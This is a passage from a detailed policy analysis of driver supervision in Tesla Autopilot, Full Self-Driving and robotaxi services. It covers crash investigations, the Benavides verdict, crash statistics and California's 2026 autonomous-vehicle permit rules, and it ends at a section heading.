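Google, Uber and Waymo paid people to supervise their test cars. Tesla sold a driver assistance system called Autopilot to the public and left the supervision to its customers. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on, when a truck coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath. The collision sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone.

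Autopilot steered to keep the car in its lane and used cruise control to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's automatic braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane. The logs contain no sign that the system detected the truck crossing from the side. This limitation was normal at the time. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said it had designed its braking systems for crossing traffic.

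The driver was therefore the only protection against a crossing truck, and he was on a road with ordinary junctions. Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering was meant for roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The software let him use it on this road anyway, and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph.

The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash. The Tesla driver had less time than that to react to the truck's turn, which began after the Tesla came over a rise, but the NTSB concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. He last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, to raise the cruising speed, and the car then travelled more than two miles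 without any input from him.

The logs don't show where the driver was looking, and the NTSB could not establish why he was inattentive. But he didn't respond to a large truck in full view, which is good evidence that he wasn't watching the road.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

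### What a hand on the wheel proves

Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. The weight of a hand was enough to register. If the sensor detected no torque for long enough, the car displayed a reminder to hold the wheel. If the driver still didn't respond, it sounded a chime, then a louder one, and eventually slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

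At Williston, the display warned the driver seven times and the first chime sounded six times. The louder chime never sounded because he responded to every warning, which required only touching the steering wheel for a few seconds. People can learn to do this without looking up.

The NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for attention because driving is mainly a visual task. A driver can pass the test while reading a phone with one hand on the wheel, or fail it while watching the road with her hands in her lap. Drivers of older Teslas could also fool the sensor by wedging an orange or a ball into the wheel to imitate a hand, according to InsideEVs.

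The warnings also came slowly. Above 45 mph, the first one appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel. In September 2016, Tesla changed this to two minutes, or three when the car was following another vehicle. It also made the automatic steering switch off after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. A United Nations regulation for Europe, adopted but not yet in force when the NTSB reported, required a first warning after 15 seconds. A car at 74 mph travels about 0.3 miles in 15 seconds and almost 2.5 miles in two minutes.

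Even the European limit could have been too long at Williston, since the truck was in view for less than 15 seconds. A camera pointed at the driver's face can trigger a warning within a few seconds, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash. By 2017, Toyota had put an eye-tracking system in its Lexus cars, and Cadillac was about to sell a car with a camera that tracked the driver's head.

### From the 2017 recommendations to the 2023 recall

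In September 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. The other five described what they would do. Tesla did not officially respond, according to a letter from NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described in Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. An NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that most recipients reply within 90 days. Tesla still hadn't replied after more than two years, Claims Journal reported. In 2021, Tesla began using cabin cameras to monitor drivers, BloombergQuint reported.

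NHTSA could have ordered a recall, but it had closed its own investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also did not take up the NTSB's request to verify that carmakers restricted their systems to suitable conditions, replying that it planned no further action (NHTSA, 2018).

The agencies disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. NHTSA had found no incident in which Tesla's systems failed to perform as designed, while the NTSB thought the design itself was part of the problem. I find the NTSB's approach more useful for driver assistance, because a system that depends on an attentive driver can be dangerous without malfunctioning if it lets the driver ignore the road for six minutes.

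Fatal crashes continued in the meantime. One killed a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California. In another, which closely resembled the Williston crash, a Tesla Model 3 hit a semitrailer at a junction in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, and one person died (NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

NHTSA later opened a much larger investigation and reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489, for example because there was too little data or the other vehicle was at fault. Teslarati quotes its breakdown of the other 467:

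- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

The 211 frontal collisions are the clearest evidence of automation complacency among customers. The accidental switch-offs are a different problem, because a driver who doesn't realise that the steering is off may wait for the car to follow a bend. A similar problem occurred in Waymo's 2018 freeway crash, when a sleeping safety driver's foot turned off the software.

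NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit software that drivers could use so freely. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records that Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. The NTSB had described the same weakness more than six years earlier.

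NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the recall had worked, after cars with the fix had been in 20 crashes (Bloomberg's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months*). As with Waymo's school bus recall, later crashes don't prove the recall had no effect. The United States still has no performance standard for driver monitoring, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

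### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage.

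Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's claims misled McGee about the car's safety, and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still undecided in November 2026.

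The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. Business groups say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers says such awards encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

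McGee's conduct was dangerous, and the jury assigned him most of the responsibility. But the crash happened 19 months after the NTSB had asked Tesla to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. This road had a stop sign, so it was not one that traffic enters and leaves only by ramps. If Tesla had enforced the limits in its 2016 manual, Autopilot probably would not have been available there, and McGee might have kept his eyes on the road.

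The civil jury could also divide responsibility by percentage, which the criminal court in the Tempe case could not. That seems a better way to handle a crash where a person behaved badly and a company had good reason to expect it.

### Full Self-Driving on city streets

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can follow a route through a city, handling turns and traffic lights. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system.

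In city driving, the customer has more failures to catch and often less time to catch each one. Suppose the car is approaching a red light at 40 mph. To stop gently, at 3 m/s², it would start braking about 53 metres from the line. A hard stop, at 8 m/s², takes about 20 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has less than two seconds to notice that it hasn't and start braking hard.

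NHTSA began investigating such failures in October 2025. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The investigation covered 2.88 million cars.

An older NHTSA investigation concerns crashes in poor visibility. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. It now covers 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report. Relying on a human backup is especially risky in poor visibility, because fog or glare that obscures the cameras' view is likely to obscure the driver's as well.

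Some customers aren't watching at all. Soha describes an NBC News investigation that found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Owners have got around the cabin camera by covering it with a folded banknote, or made eye tracking harder by wearing sunglasses. When some cars detect drowsiness, they display a message telling drivers to stay focused while using Full Self-Driving. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, objected that this might encourage tired people to switch the system on. The videos show that drivers can fall asleep without the system stopping them, but they don't show how often this happens.

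Investigators also have to establish whether the system was on. In June 2026, NHTSA began examining a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, but a driver in that position has an obvious reason to blame the car (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). After a fatal crash on a Missouri freeway, Tesla confirmed in a filing that driver assistance was engaged, but it redacted the filing, so the public cannot read its account of what happened (Lambert, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, 2026).

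### Tesla's case for supervised customer miles

Tesla argues that its software and a human driver together are safer than the human alone. It counts major collisions, meaning those in which an airbag deployed. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives its North American figures:

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
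| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | About 2.1 million |
| Average US car, by Tesla's estimate | About 699,000 |

In Europe, Tesla reports 4.1 times fewer collisions than in its manually driven cars, over more than 100 million kilometres in five countries.

Customers also supply data. The car at Williston continually recorded its speed, steering and automation status, and periodically sent these records to Tesla. A fleet of millions of cars encounters far more odd junctions and unusual road users than a test fleet can, particularly one that repeats the same loop, as Uber's did in Tempe. Replying to a customer who had just avoided a collision, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy promised that the next major version would predict hazards earlier and react faster.

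Critics object that the national average Tesla uses for comparison mixes different definitions of a crash and different kinds of driving. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer, and it reduces the system's advantage from about seven times to about two and a half times. But drivers still choose when to turn the system on, and that choice alone could produce a large difference in crash rates.

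Suppose, with invented numbers, that Teslas crash once per million miles in towns and once per five million on freeways, whether or not the system is on. If 80% of the system's miles but only 30% of manual miles are on freeways, the system will average one crash per 2.8 million miles and manual driving one per 1.3 million. The system would look about twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes. Comparing each type of road separately would solve this, but drivers may also switch the system off in heavy rain or when it starts to behave strangely, which would still skew the comparison.

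Tesla's figures are still some evidence that supervised driving is no more dangerous on average than manual driving. They are much weaker evidence that the software could drive alone, because they leave out the crashes that customers prevented. A good average also doesn't justify weak monitoring, because Tesla could make it harder for customers to fall asleep while keeping whatever benefit the software provides and collecting the same data.

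### Company monitors in Austin

In June 2025, Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin with about a dozen cars and an employee in each (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Tesla had previously relied on customers to supervise its cars. The employees, called safety monitors, rode in the front passenger seat instead of the driver's seat, where an ordinary safety driver sits, according to Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Electrek reports that the monitor had a kill switch.

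A kill switch can stop a car that is about to hit something, but it is much less useful when the safest response is to steer or when stopping would leave the car in the path of traffic. The monitor also has to decide whether a mistake is serious enough to justify a stop, whereas a driver can brake lightly and continue. Within weeks of the launch, passengers and others had filmed robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly, and NHTSA contacted Tesla (CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*).

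Tesla began testing without anyone in the front seats in December 2025 and has since gradually moved to carrying passengers without a monitor. By July 2026, Tesla claimed just over 380,000 driverless miles, compared with 2.4 million paid miles for its whole robotaxi business (Basenor, *Tesla Robotaxi Miles*, 2026).

### Two crashes under remote drivers

Tesla also lets remote employees drive its robotaxis, whereas most of its competitors' remote staff only advise the software. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two of Tesla's reported crashes that happened while a remote employee was driving.

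In July 2025, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help. A remote driver took control, sped up, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation while the car was stopped. A remote driver drove it forward into a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph, scraping the left front wing and tyre (Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*). Neither car was carrying passengers.

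Engadget reports that the monitors were behind the wheel in both crashes, although other reports put Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat. At 9 mph, a car can stop in about a metre once the brakes are on, so someone with a foot near the pedal could have prevented the January crash even with little warning. A monitor in the passenger seat would have had to use whatever stopping control Tesla provided.

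Wherever they sat, these monitors had the unusually confusing task of judging whether the remote colleague they had asked for help was driving safely. Most people would probably relax after handing the problem to a colleague. But the colleague saw the street only through cameras, and any delay in the video or the controls would have increased the distance the car travelled before responding, by about a metre for each quarter of a second at 9 mph.

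Owners have had similar trouble moving their own cars by smartphone. NHTSA closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets them do this in car parks and driveways, after finding only low-speed incidents with minor damage. Most involved parked cars, garage doors or gates, often at the start of the manoeuvre, when the owner's view was limited (Сега's *САЩ прекратиха разследване срещу Tesla за дефект в 2.6 млн. коли*).

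Two minor crashes provide little evidence about how risky Tesla's remote driving is. To calculate a crash rate, researchers would need to know how often remote employees take control and how far they drive.

### What the crash counts can show

Tesla's reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order have increased quickly since the summer of 2026.

| Point in time | Total robotaxi crash reports |
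|---|---|
| November 2025 | 9 |
| January 2026 | 14 |
| Mid-May 2026 | 17 |
| July 2026 release | 22 |
| 16 November 2026 release | 43 |

The latest total is eight Tesla Cybercab crashes, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Soha gives the release date. AutoGuide used AI to write its article, but UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays Electrek's analysis, gives the same total. The median speed before impact was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph.

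The most quoted figure covers the first five months. Electrek divided about 500,000 miles by nine crashes and got about one crash every 55,000 miles, even with a monitor in the car. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 after adjusting for unreported crashes. On those numbers, Tesla's robotaxis appear to crash about four to nine times as often as human drivers.

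Tesla's crash rate can't be compared directly with that of human drivers, because Tesla has to report contacts that few people would report to the police. IIHS estimated that 22% of automated-car crashes were serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla's nine crashes, about two would count, or four per million miles, which is almost exactly the rate IIHS found for human drivers. But NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold by the time Tesla's service began, so the share may have been higher for Tesla. If it was half, Tesla's rate would be about twice the human one. Nine crashes are too few to tell which share is right.

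Waymo is a better comparison than police reports because it reports crashes under the same order as Tesla. Its 2026 rate was below six crashes per million miles, less than a third of Tesla's early rate of 18, even though its cars had nobody aboard to prevent a crash. The cities and dates differ, but this is a more serious criticism of Tesla than the police-report comparison.

Tesla's record seems to have improved since. The driverless mileage it claimed rose from 380,000 in July to 3.11 million in its safety report of 21 October 2026. NHTSA's total rose by 21 reports between the July and November releases. The periods don't match exactly, but these figures suggest fewer than eight reports per million driverless miles, and fewer still counting monitored miles.

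Tesla also says that nobody was injured in those 3.11 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 12 injury crashes over that distance, at the benchmark rate Waymo uses. If Tesla's count is complete, it is good evidence of a low injury rate on the streets where its robotaxis operate. But those streets are mostly slow, and the distance is far too short to establish a low rate of serious injuries. The figure also excludes miles with monitors aboard, and two of the early crashes in monitored cars caused minor injuries.

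For most of the first year, Tesla withheld its written descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, which NHTSA's rules allow (Fortune, 2026). Readers could see that a car had hit an animal at 27 mph, or had crashed during a right turn, but not what the software or monitor had done. When the descriptions became public in 2026, they showed that remote employees had been driving in two of the crashes. Anyone who had counted those two as software errors was wrong, but couldn't have known it from the redacted reports.

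Even with full descriptions, the crashes of monitored cars depend on both the software and the monitor. A monitor can prevent a crash by stopping the car in time, but may cause one by stopping abruptly in traffic, and a remote driver may also cause one. Electrek argued that if the cars crashed this often with a "human babysitter", they would do worse without one. This is likely if monitors prevented more crashes than they and the remote drivers caused, but Tesla has not published the intervention records that would show whether they did. Researchers would need separate mileage and crash figures for each arrangement, along with simulations of what would have happened without each intervention.

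### A robotaxi without pedals

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable federal safety standards, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. Amazon's Zoox had instead obtained an exemption for its car without manual controls, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?*.

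NHTSA's November release included eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved cars in the Austin robotaxi fleet, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. In one, a Cybercab with a safety monitor aboard drove into a large, water-filled pothole. In another, a car carrying a passenger crossed a pavement and dropped off a kerb.

The other four crashes involved Cybercabs that Tesla had fitted with steering wheels and given to test drivers. In the fastest Cybercab crash, one hit a car on a Philadelphia highway at 53 mph. Two crashes elsewhere caused minor injuries. Tesla redacted all four descriptions. It filed the crashes as Level 2, the category for customers' driver assistance, so they don't appear among the 43 robotaxi reports. SAE International would classify the cars differently because the finished Cybercab is meant to drive itself.

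On 9 October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, Tesla could put drivers in its Model Ys during school hours while it fixes the software. It can't do that with a Cybercab that has no brake pedal, so it would have to keep those cars away from schools or take them off the road.

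## Rules on test drivers in California and elsewhere

Tesla's safety monitors in Austin rode in the passenger seat. In California, a company needs a driverless permit before it can leave the driver's seat empty, and since April 2026 it has had to test with a driver first. The state's DMV wrote its rules in stages, in 2014, 2018 and 2026.

### The rules of 2014 and 2018

California legalised testing with a driver in 2012, and the DMV issued its first rules in 2014. Companies had to register each car and driver, put the drivers through a defensive driving course and take out $5 million in insurance, according to Autoblog (2014). A one-year permit for ten cars and 20 drivers cost $150. These rules focused more on the driver than on the software, which made sense while a driver was there to correct it.

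On 2 April 2018, 15 days after the Tempe crash, the DMV began to allow driverless testing and commercial service under rules it had drafted before the crash. Companies largely judged their own evidence. CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* reported that they had to certify that they had tested the vehicle and were satisfied that it was safe for public roads. They also needed a communication link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police, but they did not have to drive a minimum number of test miles.

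If something went wrong, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that it rarely did so. In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A tiny rounding error had made the software register a loss of position, so it shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. An attentive safety driver might just have had time to take the wheel. The DMV withdrew Pony.ai's permit and later let the company resume testing with a safety driver.

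The DMV found it harder to deal with Cruise in August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles and one collided with a fire engine. It did not want to ban the company and had no power to order anything milder, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Less than two months later, one of the cars still on the road dragged the pedestrian.

### Three permits since April 2026

The California DMV adopted its third set of rules on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the steps a company must now follow, in order.

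| Permit | In the driver's seat | Miles required first, light vehicles | Miles required first, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | Another 50,000, driverless | Another 500,000, driverless |

Heavy vehicles are those of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The DMV previously kept them out of the programme, and Governor Gavin Newsom has twice rejected bills that would have required a human operator in them, according to Trucking Dive. Up to 400,000 of the miles in each phase can come from other states. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per phase. A company cannot charge passengers until it reaches deployment.

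The DMV now judges the evidence and can consult outside experts. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to satisfy the department that its system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The law firm Covington points out that the rules do not define an unreasonable risk. The DMV probably included "exacerbating injury" because of Cruise, whose car worsened the injuries of someone who was already hurt.

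California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires test drivers to have three years with a valid licence, no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured anyone in that time, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years. The company must teach them the limits of its technology and match their experience to the maturity of the system.

These standards would have done little to prevent the Tempe crash. The NTSB found that Vasquez's licence, experience and knowledge of the system played no part in it. She wasn't watching the road, and California still does not require a second operator, a camera to check the driver's attention or, in light vehicles, a limit on the driver's hours. It does require test drivers to monitor the road and be ready to take over at once, but Uber had the same rule at the time of the crash.

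### What 50,000 miles can show

By the rule of three, a car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash has, with 95% confidence, a crash rate below 3/50,000, or about one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A car could therefore complete the 50,000-mile minimum without injuring anyone and still have injury crashes up to 16 times as often as human drivers do.

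The safety driver further weakens test miles as evidence that the software is safe. If the driver prevents nine crashes out of ten, software that would crash every 1,700 miles on its own could still have a clean record. The rules do not require the test miles to be free of crashes. The company submits its crash reports with the application, and the DMV decides how to weigh them.

Ten cars driving 100 miles a day would finish the required 50,000 miles in 50 days. Waymo's fleet, at its recent pace, would need around two hours. Uber had driven 11 times the required distance on its Tempe loop without discovering that its software could not handle a jaywalker. California tries to avoid such gaps in testing by requiring miles "throughout the operational design domain", but for light vehicles it does not specify how many must be driven at night or in the rain.

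The minimum is still useful for catching very bad systems. The open-source software that Liu and colleagues tested crashed about every 330 miles, so it would have had around 150 crashes in 50,000 miles. A company also has to train drivers, work with local police and file reports for a while before it can remove the safety driver. This helps keep out companies that have impressive software but don't know how to run a fleet.

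A much higher minimum would not solve the problem. To match the human rate of injury crashes, a company would need to drive about 800,000 miles without one, which would take the same ten cars more than two years. The safety driver would still prevent some of the crashes that the test was supposed to reveal. The 50,000-mile minimum is a reasonable condition for applying to remove the safety driver, but a company needs other evidence to justify the removal.

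### Safety cases and software updates

California expects most of that evidence to come from a safety case. Every applicant must describe one, even for testing with a driver. The description must cover 14 areas, including validation, remote staff and what happens after a crash. It must also cover "artificial intelligence safety", which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines as the risks unique to machine learning.

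The company does not have to hand over all the evidence behind its argument, because the DMV thought the evidence might be too technical and voluminous. A reviewer can judge from a description whether the argument makes sense, but she has to ask for the results to tell whether the company ran enough tests with pedestrians in dark clothes or ignored the tests that went badly.

The section on crashes also leaves out whether the car should move after a crash. A company has to explain how it will report the crash, help the people involved and preserve the data. Cruise could have covered all of these items without mentioning that its cars pulled over after a side impact. After 2023, the DMV would probably ask about this, but it would be better to have the question in the rules.

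After approval, a company needs permission for seven kinds of change:

- a different automation level
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- different days or hours
- looser restrictions on driving conditions
- a new make or model of vehicle

For a light vehicle, each application requires at least 25,000 test miles and an updated description of the safety case.

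Under these rules, Waymo would have needed 25,000 new test miles to extend its service by an hour in the evening. Software updates don't require new test miles, so Waymo's August 2025 release, which made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses, would have needed none.

The DMV had proposed that companies send it a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the proposal after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the paperwork burdensome. Their objections were reasonable, since Waymo updates its software often and the DMV could hardly examine every release. But the department could have asked companies to report a few major changes, such as a new method for predicting what other road users will do, and to include the results of their regression tests.

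### Remote staff and emergency calls

The 2026 rules also cover people who help driverless cars remotely. A remote driver needs a permit from the DMV and must meet the same driving-record standards as a test driver. The employer must also explain how it will reduce fatigue, which companies that use test drivers in light vehicles do not have to do. A remote assistant needs only a driving licence and training for each type of request. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that the licence can be from another country.

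SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, also wanted individual permits for remote assistants. The DMV decided against requiring them because assistants don't drive and often change jobs. The Michigan agent's wrong answer about a school bus shows that advice can be as dangerous as driving. But a permit based on a driving record would not have prevented that mistake, and the rules do not require a second opinion before a car passes a school bus. The rules also require companies to disclose the delay on the connection between the car and its remote staff, but they set no maximum.

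When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars needed help at once. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that they answer such calls within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an emergency official's order. The legislature had already called for an emergency line and such orders in 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. Answering faster is an improvement, but the street will stay blocked unless the company has enough people to move the cars.

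San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, also wanted an indicator on the outside of the car to show whether the software was on and whether the car would stay stopped, but the DMV requires one only inside the cabin. A rescuer trying to reach someone trapped under a robotaxi would have good reason to want one on the outside.

### New reports in place of disengagement counts

The DMV has stopped collecting disengagement reports and replaced them with several narrower ones.

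| Report | What companies must report | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because the system has failed | Disengagement counts mixed failures with routine takeovers |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves them | The DMV learned of stalled robotaxis from social media and the news |
| Hard braking | Sharp braking by the software on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Other vehicles hit Cruise cars from behind |
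| Mileage | Automated miles, by type of permit | Crash counts mean little without the distance driven |
| Crashes | The full reports sent to NHTSA | Companies in commercial service did not have to send them to the DMV |

The DMV was right that the old totals were a poor measure of safety, but its new definition of a failure may leave out the takeovers that matter most. The definition covers a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. If Vasquez had been watching the road and had braked for Herzberg, California's old rules would have required Uber to report a disengagement. Under the new ones, Uber could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, since its software was working as designed. The definition also includes "degraded" performance, so the DMV could insist on a report, and it should say clearly that it will. Companies at least can't omit a failure on the grounds that their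 simulation predicts no crash would have followed.

The other definitions have gaps too. Many of the cars that stopped during the San Francisco blackout later completed their trips. Any that did so without a person driving or retrieving them would not count as immobilised, however long they blocked the street. The braking report leaves out roads with limits below 35 mph, which include many city streets. It also covers only braking by the software, so it would omit cases where the software failed to brake for a pedestrian and the safety driver braked instead.

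### Police notices and targeted restrictions

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to the company. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. The notice carries no set penalty, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee complains that it is unclear what the DMV will do with it.

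After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company employee, and the DMV depends on the company to forward it. This is a poor arrangement, given that Cruise's first reports left out the most important fact about its crash. When there is no traffic stop, the officer has to send the DMV a copy directly. The DMV could require officers to do the same after every stop.

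The DMV's most useful new power is to restrict a permit without suspending it. It can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours, keep the cars off certain roads or out of bad weather, or require a test driver on board. It can do this immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company can have the restriction lifted by showing that it has fixed the problem.

With this power, the DMV would not have needed Cruise's consent to halve its fleet in 2023. If Waymo's cars were passing school buses in California as they did in Austin, the department could order test drivers back into the cars during school hours. But it can only do so if the car has controls for a driver to use, and Tesla's Cybercab, which has no pedals, does not. The department also has to find out about the problem quickly, which depends on good reports.

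According to Covington, the Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge the rules in court, and state and federal politicians want to overturn them. Requirements for equipment such as the cabin indicator may also conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design.

### Arizona, Pennsylvania and the NTSB's advice

Arizona asked companies for much less. Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash, that let a car operate with nobody inside once the company had certified in writing that, among other things, the car could obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if it failed. For a test with a person in the driver's seat, Arizona required little beyond a licensed driver, registration and insurance. The state assumed that the driver made the test safe and did not ask how Uber ensured that she was watching the road. Ducey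 suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death.

Pennsylvania's transport department addressed the driver's attention more directly. Its 2018 guidance called for a second operator when a test car exceeded 25 mph, unless the driver had enhanced training. The speed threshold is sensible because a late reaction is much less likely to kill someone at lower speeds. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 25 metres from 45 mph.

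The training exception is harder to defend. Training teaches a driver how to take over, but Vasquez was already trained and failed because she had stopped watching the road. A colleague in the next seat would have been a better remedy. The guidance was also voluntary. A 2022 Pennsylvania law allows companies to run cars without a driver if they have a certificate from the transport department.

Arizona did not adopt the expert review of testing applications that the NTSB recommended in 2019. Its 2021 law on automated vehicles kept written certification, so the company still judges its own evidence. The NTSB also asked the national association of state motor vehicle agencies to encourage other states to adopt such a review. California's 2026 rules come fairly close to that recommendation, but they don't specifically require a company to explain what it will do about an inattentive driver.

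NHTSA has not adopted the NTSB's main recommendation to the agency, which was to require companies to submit safety self-assessments and then evaluate them. Covington reports that the assessments were still voluntary in 2026, that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, and that companies tend to submit general descriptions of their products. Since 2021, NHTSA has instead required crash reports, which help it find defects after people have been exposed to them, whereas the NTSB wanted the safeguards checked beforehand.

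No federal rule specifies when a safety driver may leave the car. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, but those standards include no driving test for the software. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme with independent assessments of automated driving systems. Careful companies could use it to demonstrate their safety, though careless ones would not have to join.

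In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have made safety assessments mandatory, but the Senate did not pass it. In February 2026, House members introduced a new bill with the same name that would require companies to prepare a safety case.

### The UN, Britain and China

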